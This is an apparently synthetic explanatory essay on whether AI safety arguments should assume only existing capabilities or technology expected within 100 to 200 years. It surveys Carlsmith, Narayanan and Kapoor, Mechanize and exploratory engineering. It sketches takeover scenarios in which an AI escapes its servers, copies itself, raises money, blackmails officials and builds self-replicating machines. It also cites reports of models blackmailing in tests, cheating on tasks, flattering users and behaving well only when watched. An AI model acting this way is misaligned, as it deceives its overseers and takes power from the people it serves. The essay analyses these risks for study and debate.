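# How far ahead AI safety arguments should look: existing capabilities or those expected within 100 to 200 years

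## The question and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world against humanity's will, whether or not anyone dies. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how likely a takeover is. They also disagree about the more basic question of how far beyond present technology an argument for the danger may go in its assumptions (the argument's horizon). Some people hold that a safety argument should assume only capabilities already demonstrated. Others would also allow technology that known physics permits and that people expect within 100 to 200 years, because AI might bring it much sooner.

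The difference is easiest to see in a takeover scenario, a description of how a takeover could happen. Suppose a company trains a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and its goals turn out to conflict with the company's. In one scenario, the AI finds security holes in the company's servers and copies itself onto computers elsewhere. It makes money on financial markets, hires people who never learn who is paying them, and blackmails a few officials. After some years it controls enough servers, factories and weapons that no government can shut it down.

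The other version is the same up to the escape. Then the AI designs microscopic machines that can build copies of themselves, pays a laboratory to make the first few, and waits while they multiply. Soon it has an arsenal that no army can oppose.

One version of the AI safety argument relies on machines that nobody can build today. The other relies on hacking, blackmail and rented servers, which already exist. The question is whether a careful arguer may use both versions or only the second.

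### What a takeover argument has to show

A scenario is only part of an argument. Anyone who concludes that AI takeover is a real danger must believe that people will build AI powerful enough to attempt it, that the AI's goals may conflict with human goals, and that the attempt could succeed.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) spells this out in six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to make than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems in use will seek power in these ways, with very harmful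 results. The fifth is that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. The sixth, a value judgement, is that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later.

Other authors divide the argument differently. AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about the future of AI, takes the building of superhuman AI as given and asks whether such systems will have goals, whether the goals will be bad, and whether the systems will achieve them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) list the ways humanity could survive. If the science stalls, or governments ban the research, nobody builds extremely powerful AI. If the AI's goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, there is no fatal conflict. If people can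 reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, the AI cannot win. Each way of surviving makes one of the claims false, which is some reason to think the claims divide the subject properly.

The dispute about horizons matters mostly for whether people will build such AI and whether it could win. Cappelen and colleagues choose a time frame of a few thousand years, so they can treat some familiar objections, such as that language models will never learn to plan or that training data will run out, as mattering more to the next few decades than to the long run. An author with a twenty-year horizon has to answer those objections. The horizon also affects whether the AI could win, because an AI with technology a century ahead of its opponents' has many more ways to win than one without it.

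Whether an AI's goals conflict with those of humans depends less on the time horizon, because an AI can have the wrong goals with or without nanomachines. The horizon still matters somewhat, since, as Carlsmith notes, it can affect how much evidence present systems provide about future risks. But the question of goals is separate enough that some authors set it aside. Holden Karnofsky asks only whether AI systems would defeat humanity if they tried, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, asks much the same question in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

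Karnofsky, though, counts it as a defeat if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, while Vermeer's team counted only the death of every human, which is much harder to bring about than a takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in secure control would have no deadline, so it could take over with modest means and develop whatever else it needed afterwards. The word "doom" is similarly ambiguous. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some insiders use it to mean literal extinction and others use it to mean something broader.

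### Existing AI and existing tools

The rule that a safety argument may assume only demonstrated capabilities can be called the existing-capabilities restriction. It is ambiguous because a takeover scenario includes both an AI and the tools it uses. An argument could apply the restriction to the AI, the tools, both, or neither.

| | Tools that exist | Tools that nobody has yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI that exists | A model now on sale escapes from a test, copies itself to rented servers and starts to raise money | A model no better than today's runs the fully automated arms factories of 2080 |
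| AI that nobody has yet | A superintelligence takes over through hacking, trading and paid helpers | A superintelligence designs self-replicating machines and has a laboratory build them |

The restriction to existing capabilities is severe when it applies to both the AI and its tools. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, found that AI systems could not yet create loss-of-control scenarios and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might. If so, someone who argues only from existing AI and tools has no takeover scenario to offer. But such findings go out of date quickly, because each new model changes what AI can do.

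People seldom discuss existing AI with future tools, though the combination is reasonable to consider. Carlsmith thinks that a misaligned system could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons much more easily than anything that depends on human labour. A mediocre AI in charge of enough of them might do harm that it cannot do now.

Most of the interesting argument concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. Karnofsky recounts the "standard" argument, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI vastly more intelligent than humans develops weapons that are cheap, quick to build and stronger than any military. His second version relies on neither vast intelligence nor such weapons. Its AI systems are only about as capable as people, but they are extremely numerous, and they get their start through hacking, money and human recruits. Vermeer also assumes future AI and familiar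 dangers. His team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, which he contrasts with stories in which a superintelligence wipes everyone out with nanotechnology. The two men reach rather different conclusions, but both start from the common assumption that future AI would use tools that exist today.

This position has some difficulties. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability includes outperforming the best humans at tasks like scientific research. An AI of that kind would presumably invent things, so it seems arbitrary to assume that ability but exclude the inventions. Even the human-level systems Karnofsky describes go on to research new weapons, including biological ones, and to build military robots. It is also unclear what counts as "existing". Vermeer's team predicted, without a demonstration, that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly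 100 percent lethality. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* lists wealth, persuasion and hacking alongside new superweapons and "things we've never thought of at all", without separating what exists from what does not.

The best defence of the combination is that it handicaps the AI. If an AI could win with only present tools, nobody has to settle what future tools will be like, because extra options would hardly make the AI weaker. This is a sensible argument, but the AI's opponents will also have advanced. Carlsmith points out that a system's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its own time, which may themselves use AI. A scenario that pits a future AI against today's computer security therefore handicaps both sides, and it is not obvious which side it handicaps more.

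### Calendar dates and technological distance

In this dispute, a horizon of 100 to 200 years is better understood as technological distance, meaning the number of years of research that humans would need to reach a technology without AI's help. Once AI does some of the research, the technology could arrive sooner, so the horizon doesn't imply an arrival date between 2126 and 2226.

A little arithmetic shows by how much. Let *D* be the technological distance, let *t* be the number of years before AI begins to speed up research, and let *k* be the factor by which it then does so. The technology arrives after

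*t* + (*D* − *t*) / *k* years.

Suppose a technology is 150 years away for unaided humans, and AI begins to speed up research in ten years. The technology then arrives in 80 years if AI doubles the pace of research, and in 24 years if AI multiplies it by ten. The tenfold increase matches the chapter heading "A century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

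The formula is crude because it assumes a single factor for all research. Some kinds of science, as Carlsmith observes, need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which faster thinking does not speed up as much. A feasible technology may also never arrive, because people may never pay for the work. Even so, whether the horizon should stop at 100 years or at 200 matters much less than how much AI will accelerate research. With a tenfold speed-up, technologies at distances of 100 and 200 years arrive in 19 and 29 years, only a decade apart. With a twofold speed-up, they arrive in 55 and 105 years.

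The figure of 100 to 200 years is a convention that does not follow from physics or from any model of how technology develops, and other authors choose quite different horizons. The *International AI Safety Report* covers what AI might do between now and 2030, according to a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Carlsmith picked 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims tested, and he adds that his main arguments do not depend on a date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Cappelen and colleagues prefer a horizon of millennia.

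A 2023 exchange on an online forum about an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shows how loosely people arrive at such numbers. One participant expected that engineers would build chips that run a "mild superintelligence" on no more energy than a human brain uses, so that a phone or other personal device could host one. Another agreed that this was possible, but not soon, and guessed that superintelligence would take 100 to 200 years. The first participant's estimate was 10 to 30 years.

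The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but they were partly estimates of different things. The person with the longer estimate had been thinking of a self-improving system, running on exotic hardware, that could outperform all of humanity, and asked what "mild superintelligence" meant only after giving the estimate. The reply was that "mild" meant perhaps two to ten times as intelligent as a human. The longer estimate was also a calendar date that already accounted for AI's help, because its author expected less advanced AI to play an important part in developing the hardware. Someone who read "100 to 200 years" as the time the technology would take without that help, and then shortened it to allow for AI research, would be counting the help twice.

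Neither participant offered a calculation, and it is hard to see how either could have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied to Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) with a comparison to aviation. A forecaster would have needed a very good model of flight to say in advance whether heavier-than-air flight was 50, 100 or 500 years away. Not knowing the date does not justify calling the event either imminent or remote.

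### Truth, persuasion and action

Disputes about how far ahead to look often go unresolved because people are answering different questions. Some are asking whether an AI could develop and use a future technology, and how likely that is. Others are asking what persuades a given audience, or what justifies acting now.

The 2013 online discussion *For FAI* shows how easily people mix questions of truth with questions of persuasion. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older term for advanced AI that is safe for humanity.) One participant called it unnecessary to bring up molecular nanotechnology, the proposed machines that build products by placing molecules one at a time, because it was a "burdensome detail" and "needlessly science-fictional". The first reason is about truth, since a story that requires one particular technology is less probable than one that leaves the means open. The second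 is about how an audience will react, so someone could accept one reason without the other.

The worry about audiences has some basis. The blogger titotal, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, reports that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, cited one such imagined machine as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". Such reactions matter when an advocate chooses examples, but they have no bearing on whether anyone could build the machine, which is a question for chemists and engineers. Likewise, an advocate who leaves nanotechnology out of a talk to avoid laughter has not conceded that an AI would have to do without it.

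The decision to act now needs its own standard. One has to compare how soon a danger might come with the lead time of the protection, meaning the time needed to develop it and put it in place, and then ask what else the same people and money could do. A distant danger can call for work today if the lead time is longer than the time until the danger arrives. MIRI argues that it would be little comfort to learn that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability) was 200 years away if safe AGI were 250 years away. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep people from addressing the harm that AI does to society today. Their objection concerns the work that this focus displaces, so it would have force even if every claim in the long-horizon argument were true.

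## The case for arguing only from what exists

People who want safety arguments to stay close to present technology rarely state their full reasoning, but most of it comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Costly action needs reasons that other people can check.
2. Nobody can check claims about systems that nobody has built.
3. Therefore, claims about such systems cannot justify costly action.

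The conclusion follows if the premises are true, though it is narrower than it looks. Someone who accepts it can still think that AI will probably take over the world, but can't use that belief as a reason to ask a government to ban or license anything.

In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt gave an early example of a reason that others can check. He calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which recounts Graunt's work, contrasts his figure with "P(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.

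### Three ways to back up a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended both premises in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write about extinction, but most of their reasoning also applies to takeover, since nobody has observed either.

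Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first premise on political grounds. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate is not enough. Such limits include restrictions on open releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. They do not object to forecasts of extinction as scholarship or as a guide for private companies, so their version of the premise applies only to government coercion. A charity could still pay for research into unlikely dangers.

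For the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One way is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and although which drivers count as similar is partly a matter of taste, different choices might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. People have tried to do the same for AI, using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that AI differs from car insurance only in degree, since no event has one correct set of comparisons.

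Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is a family of estimates that assume a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions much less reliable than the asteroid ones. Even if they were sound, they would help predict when such a system might arrive, but not whether people could control it.

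That leaves personal judgment as the basis for forecasts. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among experienced forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models in the participants' written reasons, only the sort of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI. Splitting the question into parts, as Carlsmith does with his six premises, helps a little because some parts have precedents, such as companies' incentives to use a profitable technology. But the product of six probabilities is no better grounded than the least grounded of them.

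A good track record might make up for a missing explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the truth, while the other never goes below 1 percent, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Suppose we score them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If *ε* is the lowest probability the second forecaster will report, the gap between their average scores is about *ε*²/4. The scores for single events have a variance of about 0.1, so the number of forecasts needed to notice the gap is roughly

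0.1 / (*ε*²/4)².

With *ε* at 0.01, that comes to about 160 million, in line with the roughly 100 million that Narayanan and Kapoor report. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, they estimate about a trillion.

These numbers depend heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough, which is large but feasible for a tournament. But detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000 would take about a hundred times as many questions, all about even rarer events, and someone who did well on them might still know nothing about AI.

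Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to lean upwards when unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. It is reasonable to place the burden there, but leaving out those reasons makes it harder to tell whether the estimates are too high.

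### What follows from not knowing

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. In 2024 they asked for policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, proposes measures including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report harmful incidents, more money for research on AI risks, and more technical expertise in government. They call their general approach resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage from shocks nobody predicted. They oppose requiring licences to build powerful models and banning open releases.

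The most common objection is that uncertainty about the risk also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. A reader raised it in the first comment on the 2024 essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can they say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase it? And if a policy should help even when the risk is negligible, shouldn't it also help when the risk is high?

The objection is partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify doing so, whatever the risk turns out to be. But this reply supports only refusing to impose restrictions, not the claim that restrictions would make things worse. That claim is a prediction about future AI and needs evidence like any other prediction.

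One of their recommendations also seems to fail their own policy test. In the 2025 essay they prefer policies that stay harmless if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Yet they cautiously recommend promoting open releases, which they say might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course, but a government cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

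A product manager at Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, defended the use of numerical probabilities in a reply to the 2024 essay, arguing that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, while a probability at least shows what someone believes. Changes in a probability are also informative. In the reply's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had expected such an attack, raises theirs only to 10.2 percent.

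The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1 percent chance, and would put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand if the attack happened, must already put that risk at one in 100,000 or more (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001), which is at least ten times the sceptic's stated figure. The error somewhat helps the case for using probabilities, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that extinction was very unlikely.

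Still, the reply does not answer the main objection, because an estimate can help people find their own inconsistencies and still be no basis for a law. It also implies that the exact figures matter less to a policymaker than the list of warning signs forecasters draw up along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse something close to that, forecasts of milestones such as AI's effect on employment, because these can later be checked against what happened.

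The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the first premise more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group objects to the step from "we are very uncertain" to "we should act as if it is safe". Its example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extended the infection curve and expected a disaster. The other pointed out that most things do not change very quickly, and doubted the very bad scenarios without being able to say exactly why. A person who waited for proof that the virus would spread everywhere would have waited too long.

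One can always pick an example in which the worriers were right, but the group also mentions one in which they were wrong, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. And in March 2020 there were already infections to count, and doctors knew what earlier epidemics had done. The pandemic example is therefore a good argument against demanding certainty before acting, but a weaker one against asking for some observation to start from.

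### Risks that might be zero

Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero, and that further observation or research could tell us. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk when astronomers gave it a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, because better measurements would show whether it was going to hit. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it reflects how unpredictable the future is, which more observation would do little to reduce.

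The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction doesn't hold. Forecasters also disagree a lot about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Learning facts that nobody knows yet, such as China's plans for Taiwan, could settle much of that disagreement too.

Even if the distinction holds, it does not obviously support arguing only from what exists. Astronomers were right to track YR4 while its risk was speculative. And if research could show whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, then people can at least partly check claims about unbuilt systems, and the second premise is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. They object to restricting AI before that research is done.

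### A horizon of decades

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves look beyond existing AI. Much of their 2025 essay describes a world with far more advanced AI than existed when they wrote it, and they expect the economic and social changes to take decades. They decline to look beyond that world. They argue that at the start of the industrial revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They think people will be better placed to prepare for the next world once the one they describe has arrived.

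The AI Futures Project could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to say how far off that limit is, so it guessed 50 to 100 years, based on the gap between industrialisation and electrification. It added that it could not rule out 25 years or 200. If the limit is near the upper end, Narayanan and Kapoor's horizon is about as long as the one their opponents want, and the disagreement is about what will happen in that period.

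They say that it will not contain a superintelligence, an idea they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In their view, intelligence is not a single scale that can rank a mouse, a person and a future machine. They think the thing that matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People have gained power through tools without much change in their brains, and they expect people who work with AI to keep gaining it. They therefore expect few important tasks where AI far outperforms such people, as it does in chess.

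The AI Futures Project replies that a scale can be clear at its ends even if it is vague in the middle. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. It also sees no reason to think the best humans have reached the limit of what is possible, since other humans keep breaking their records.

This part of the dispute matters less than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They doubt that AI will turn those capabilities into power, because they expect companies and governments to grant it autonomy slowly, after testing it on less important work. This prediction about how institutions will behave over several decades may be right, but nobody can yet check it or the prediction of an AI takeover.

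A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, an online journal, drew the further conclusion that even if superintelligence does become a danger one day, whatever we do now to prepare will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong target. The reviewer adds that this objection applies only to aggressive safety laws, not to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The argument depends on how far off the danger is and does not need the second premise, since a claim can be well supported and still too vague to act on. Its weakness is that some preparations, such as building a government's ability to inspect AI companies, do not need a precise target.

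The two have since revised some of this. In a September 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they regretted the word "normal", which some readers had taken to mean that adapting to AI would be easy, and said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the economy but not of the dangers. They write that restrictions based on anticipated harm, which their original argument ruled out, are sometimes warranted but need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has already happened.

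Narayanan and Kapoor also separate two arguments that readers had confused. AI spreads slowly through the economy because companies have to redesign their work to use it, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for this. Narayanan and Kapoor have human attackers in mind, though a hostile AI that had escaped its developers wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption offers much less protection against such attackers.

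### Claims that present models can test

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, also defend the second premise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give future AI systems goals very unlike ours, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. The Mechanize founders' criticism concerns the AI and its goals rather than the tools it might use.

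Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems as well as superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a demonstration with a real superintelligence. But a theory that applies only to machines nobody has built is unfalsifiable in practice, meaning no observation could count against it. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make language models behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

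Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from present models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and flattery of users, which they take as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are very human. Since both sides can claim the same incidents, neither the "alien drives" theory nor the "human drives" theory is precise enough for these incidents to support it over the other.

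Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI models' friendly behaviour proves little, since developers trained them to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anyone's friendly behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we dismiss the idea unless we have specific evidence for it. In the annotated reply *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points out that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying.

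Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows what is at stake. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model would take over if it could, and let *E* be its good behaviour so far. Then

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds of *H* before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false).

If a hostile model would behave well while it is weak, both probabilities are close to 1, so the evidence hardly changes the odds and we are left with whatever we believed at the start. With the colleague, that belief comes from a lifetime among people who bring cookies and do not poison them, but we have no such record for AI. So the lack of comparable cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor use against those who predict disaster, also weakens the reassuring analogy. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reply, gets the balance about right. It grants that the arguments predicting extinction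 are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but denies that this makes them wrong, and observes that much depends on one's prior beliefs.

Readers who replied to Barnett and colleagues on an online forum objected more generally that some failures may not appear, or may be trivial to correct, until systems are very capable. In those cases, a logical argument is the only warning available. This is a fair point, but a logical argument is only as certain as its premises, and the premises here are about how training shapes goals, which is a question for experiment.

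Other readers doubted the motives of people who run a company that speeds up AI. Barnett answered that his views were older than the company, and someone else noted that MIRI's staff also earn their living from a position on AI risk. This dispute is irrelevant to whether the theory makes predictions.

In a separate online debate, one participant argued that a theory can be testable against one rival but not another. People who warned about AI long ago predicted that general, goal-directed systems would arrive within our lifetimes, and many experts disagreed, so events could show who was right. Other people also expected such systems but thought they would be harmless, and in that disagreement neither side had made distinctive predictions. The objection was that a theory can also be empty in its own right if it allows every possible outcome.

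A prediction does not favour one theory over another if everyone in the field would have made it. A reader of the Mechanize essay had seen people credit MIRI with foreseeing "reward hacking", in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. But researchers had described this in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

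Long-horizon claims therefore differ a good deal in how far present models can test them.

| Claim | What present models can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives AI aims that its developers did not intend | Whether models cheat or flatter, and whether more training removes the habit | Whether such aims would be dangerous in a far more capable AI |
| AI behaves well only while people are watching | Whether behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use | Whether a more capable AI would conceal the difference |
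| AI will far outperform trained people at forecasting and persuasion | The result of direct contests | If people hold their own, whether later models would beat them |
| Testing and repair will fail once an AI is able to take over | Whether repairs to one model still work on the next | The claim itself |

On the third claim, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. This is a good example of what critics of long-horizon arguments ask for, a statement about future AI that could be shown to be wrong.

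The last claim is the most important and the hardest to test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to defeat humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many stages in between. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they argue that AI systems at a similar stage would give people time to notice and correct problems. People can check whether such a stage exists only by reaching it, and even then nobody could confirm in advance that the lessons learned there would hold for a stronger AI.

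### A baseline that moves

The most serious problem with restricting arguments to existing capabilities is that each new model changes what AI can do, so the same argument can break the rule one year and satisfy it the next. Barnett and colleagues consider the most plausible future risks to be those with direct precedents in existing systems. By that standard, there was little reason to worry about AI deception until a model had deceived someone.

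Narayanan and Kapoor's own writing on computer security shows how the existing capabilities an argument relies on can change. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding security holes tended to favour defenders, and that limiting access would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. By May 2026 they thought AI might upset the balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. The two positions are consistent, because the first allowed for such a change. But someone who broke the rule in 2025 by arguing from the capabilities expected in 2026 would have been better prepared.

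A defender of the rule can say that conclusions should change when the evidence does. A court acquits for lack of proof and may convict a year later when a witness turns up, and nobody thinks the first verdict was foolish. This is a good answer for most harms, because people can repair the damage and improve the rules. It fails when the first demonstration of an ability is also the disaster, or when protection takes longer to build than the time between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that limiting access to the best models gives at most a few months before others catch up, and few hospitals could rebuild their computer systems in that time.

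One solution is to let people argue from measured trends as well as existing systems. They could then assume an ability that no model has yet if a steady series of measurements points to it. Narayanan and Kapoor ought to accept this in principle, because astronomers use the same method to estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. It would also have let people worried about AI make their case in March 2020.

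The amendment removes much of the arbitrariness, since an argument no longer suddenly becomes acceptable. However, astronomers can extend the curve and also know roughly what size of asteroid would ruin the world's harvests, whereas nobody knows what point on the many AI curves corresponds to the ability to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, a 2023 language model whose reported score in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam revealed very little about whether it could practise law. A trend in test scores is evidence about future test scores, but predicting a takeover from it also requires an argument about what the scores mean, and that argument is as hard to check as the ones the restriction was supposed to keep out.

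A few years of measurements may support a forecast a few years ahead, but they are weak evidence about the next century, when the methods, hardware and tests will all have changed. They also help only with technology that already exists in some weaker form. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself molecule by molecule, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and a takeover scenario that includes such machines has to start from physics and chemistry.

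## The case for reasoning about technology not yet built

Engineers can sometimes work out what a machine would do long before anyone can build it. K. Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, named this practice exploratory engineering. Many long-horizon arguments depend on it because it lets people reason about distant technology from physics when there is no trend to extend.

The engineer first chooses a function, such as carrying a satellite into orbit, and then designs a device to perform it, using only materials and processes that scientists already understand and leaving generous allowances for error. Next, the engineer uses known physics to check whether the device would break, overheat or run out of energy. If the design passes, the engineer concludes that some device at least this good is possible.

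Drexler reduces the method to three rules in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, excerpted on Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes* page. The rules are to study systems that current tools can't build, ask only questions that current science can answer, and think like an engineer. The last rule is mostly about safety margins. If a prediction might be off by 10 percent for reasons nobody understands, an engineer can add a 50 percent margin without waiting for scientists to explain the error.

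The usual example is the space rocket. According to a 2013 review of Drexler's book on the website Fourmilab, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. He had no idea how to build the engines, the tanks or the guidance system. What he had was physics, including the formula for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its propellant:

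*v* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here *v* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass before the burn, and *m*₁ is its mass afterwards. In modern figures, reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. A single-stage rocket would have to be 88 percent propellant. If the exhaust were a fifth slower, it would have to be 93 percent propellant, which leaves very little for tanks, engines and cargo. With two stages that each supply half the speed, propellant makes up only 66 percent of the mass at the start of each burn, or 74 percent with the slower exhaust. The two-stage rocket is more complicated, but it is a better proof that orbit is possible because it still works if the engine performs worse than expected.

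Tsiolkovsky's analysis showed that some rocket could reach orbit, but it didn't establish which one people would build. The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 burned kerosene, and that doesn't count against his analysis.

In *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) excludes wormholes from the method because the physics behind them is too new. He also excludes much better long-range weather forecasts, because they would need a theory that nobody has, and predicting a scientific discovery is different from designing a machine. These limits give the method much of its credibility, but they also rule out many of the things that people imagine a superintelligence might do.

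### What a feasible design leaves open

Even if a design passes every check, that doesn't tell us when it will be built. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows the manufacturing technology Drexler describes, but points out that it could take a few more centuries of steady progress, or millennia of slower progress. Hanson guesses that researchers covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, and that the rest will take one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his guess about past progress implies about 60 to 240 more years. One reader replied that the estimate was reasonable if human minds did all the work. Read that way, it is a rough estimate of technological distance.

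The method also gives little information about the cost of developing a technology. Drexler estimates that a mature molecular factory could make products for about twenty cents a kilogram in materials and energy. This covers running the factory but not the research needed to build the first one. There may be no profitable way to do that research. Szabo mentions a "product desert", a stretch of development in which no intermediate step yields anything people want to buy.

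Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* warns against relying on Drexler's nanotechnology to solve climate change, because nobody knows how long it would take to develop. That is good advice about a technology's benefits, but when the technology could be dangerous, the same uncertainty is a reason not to assume that it won't be developed.

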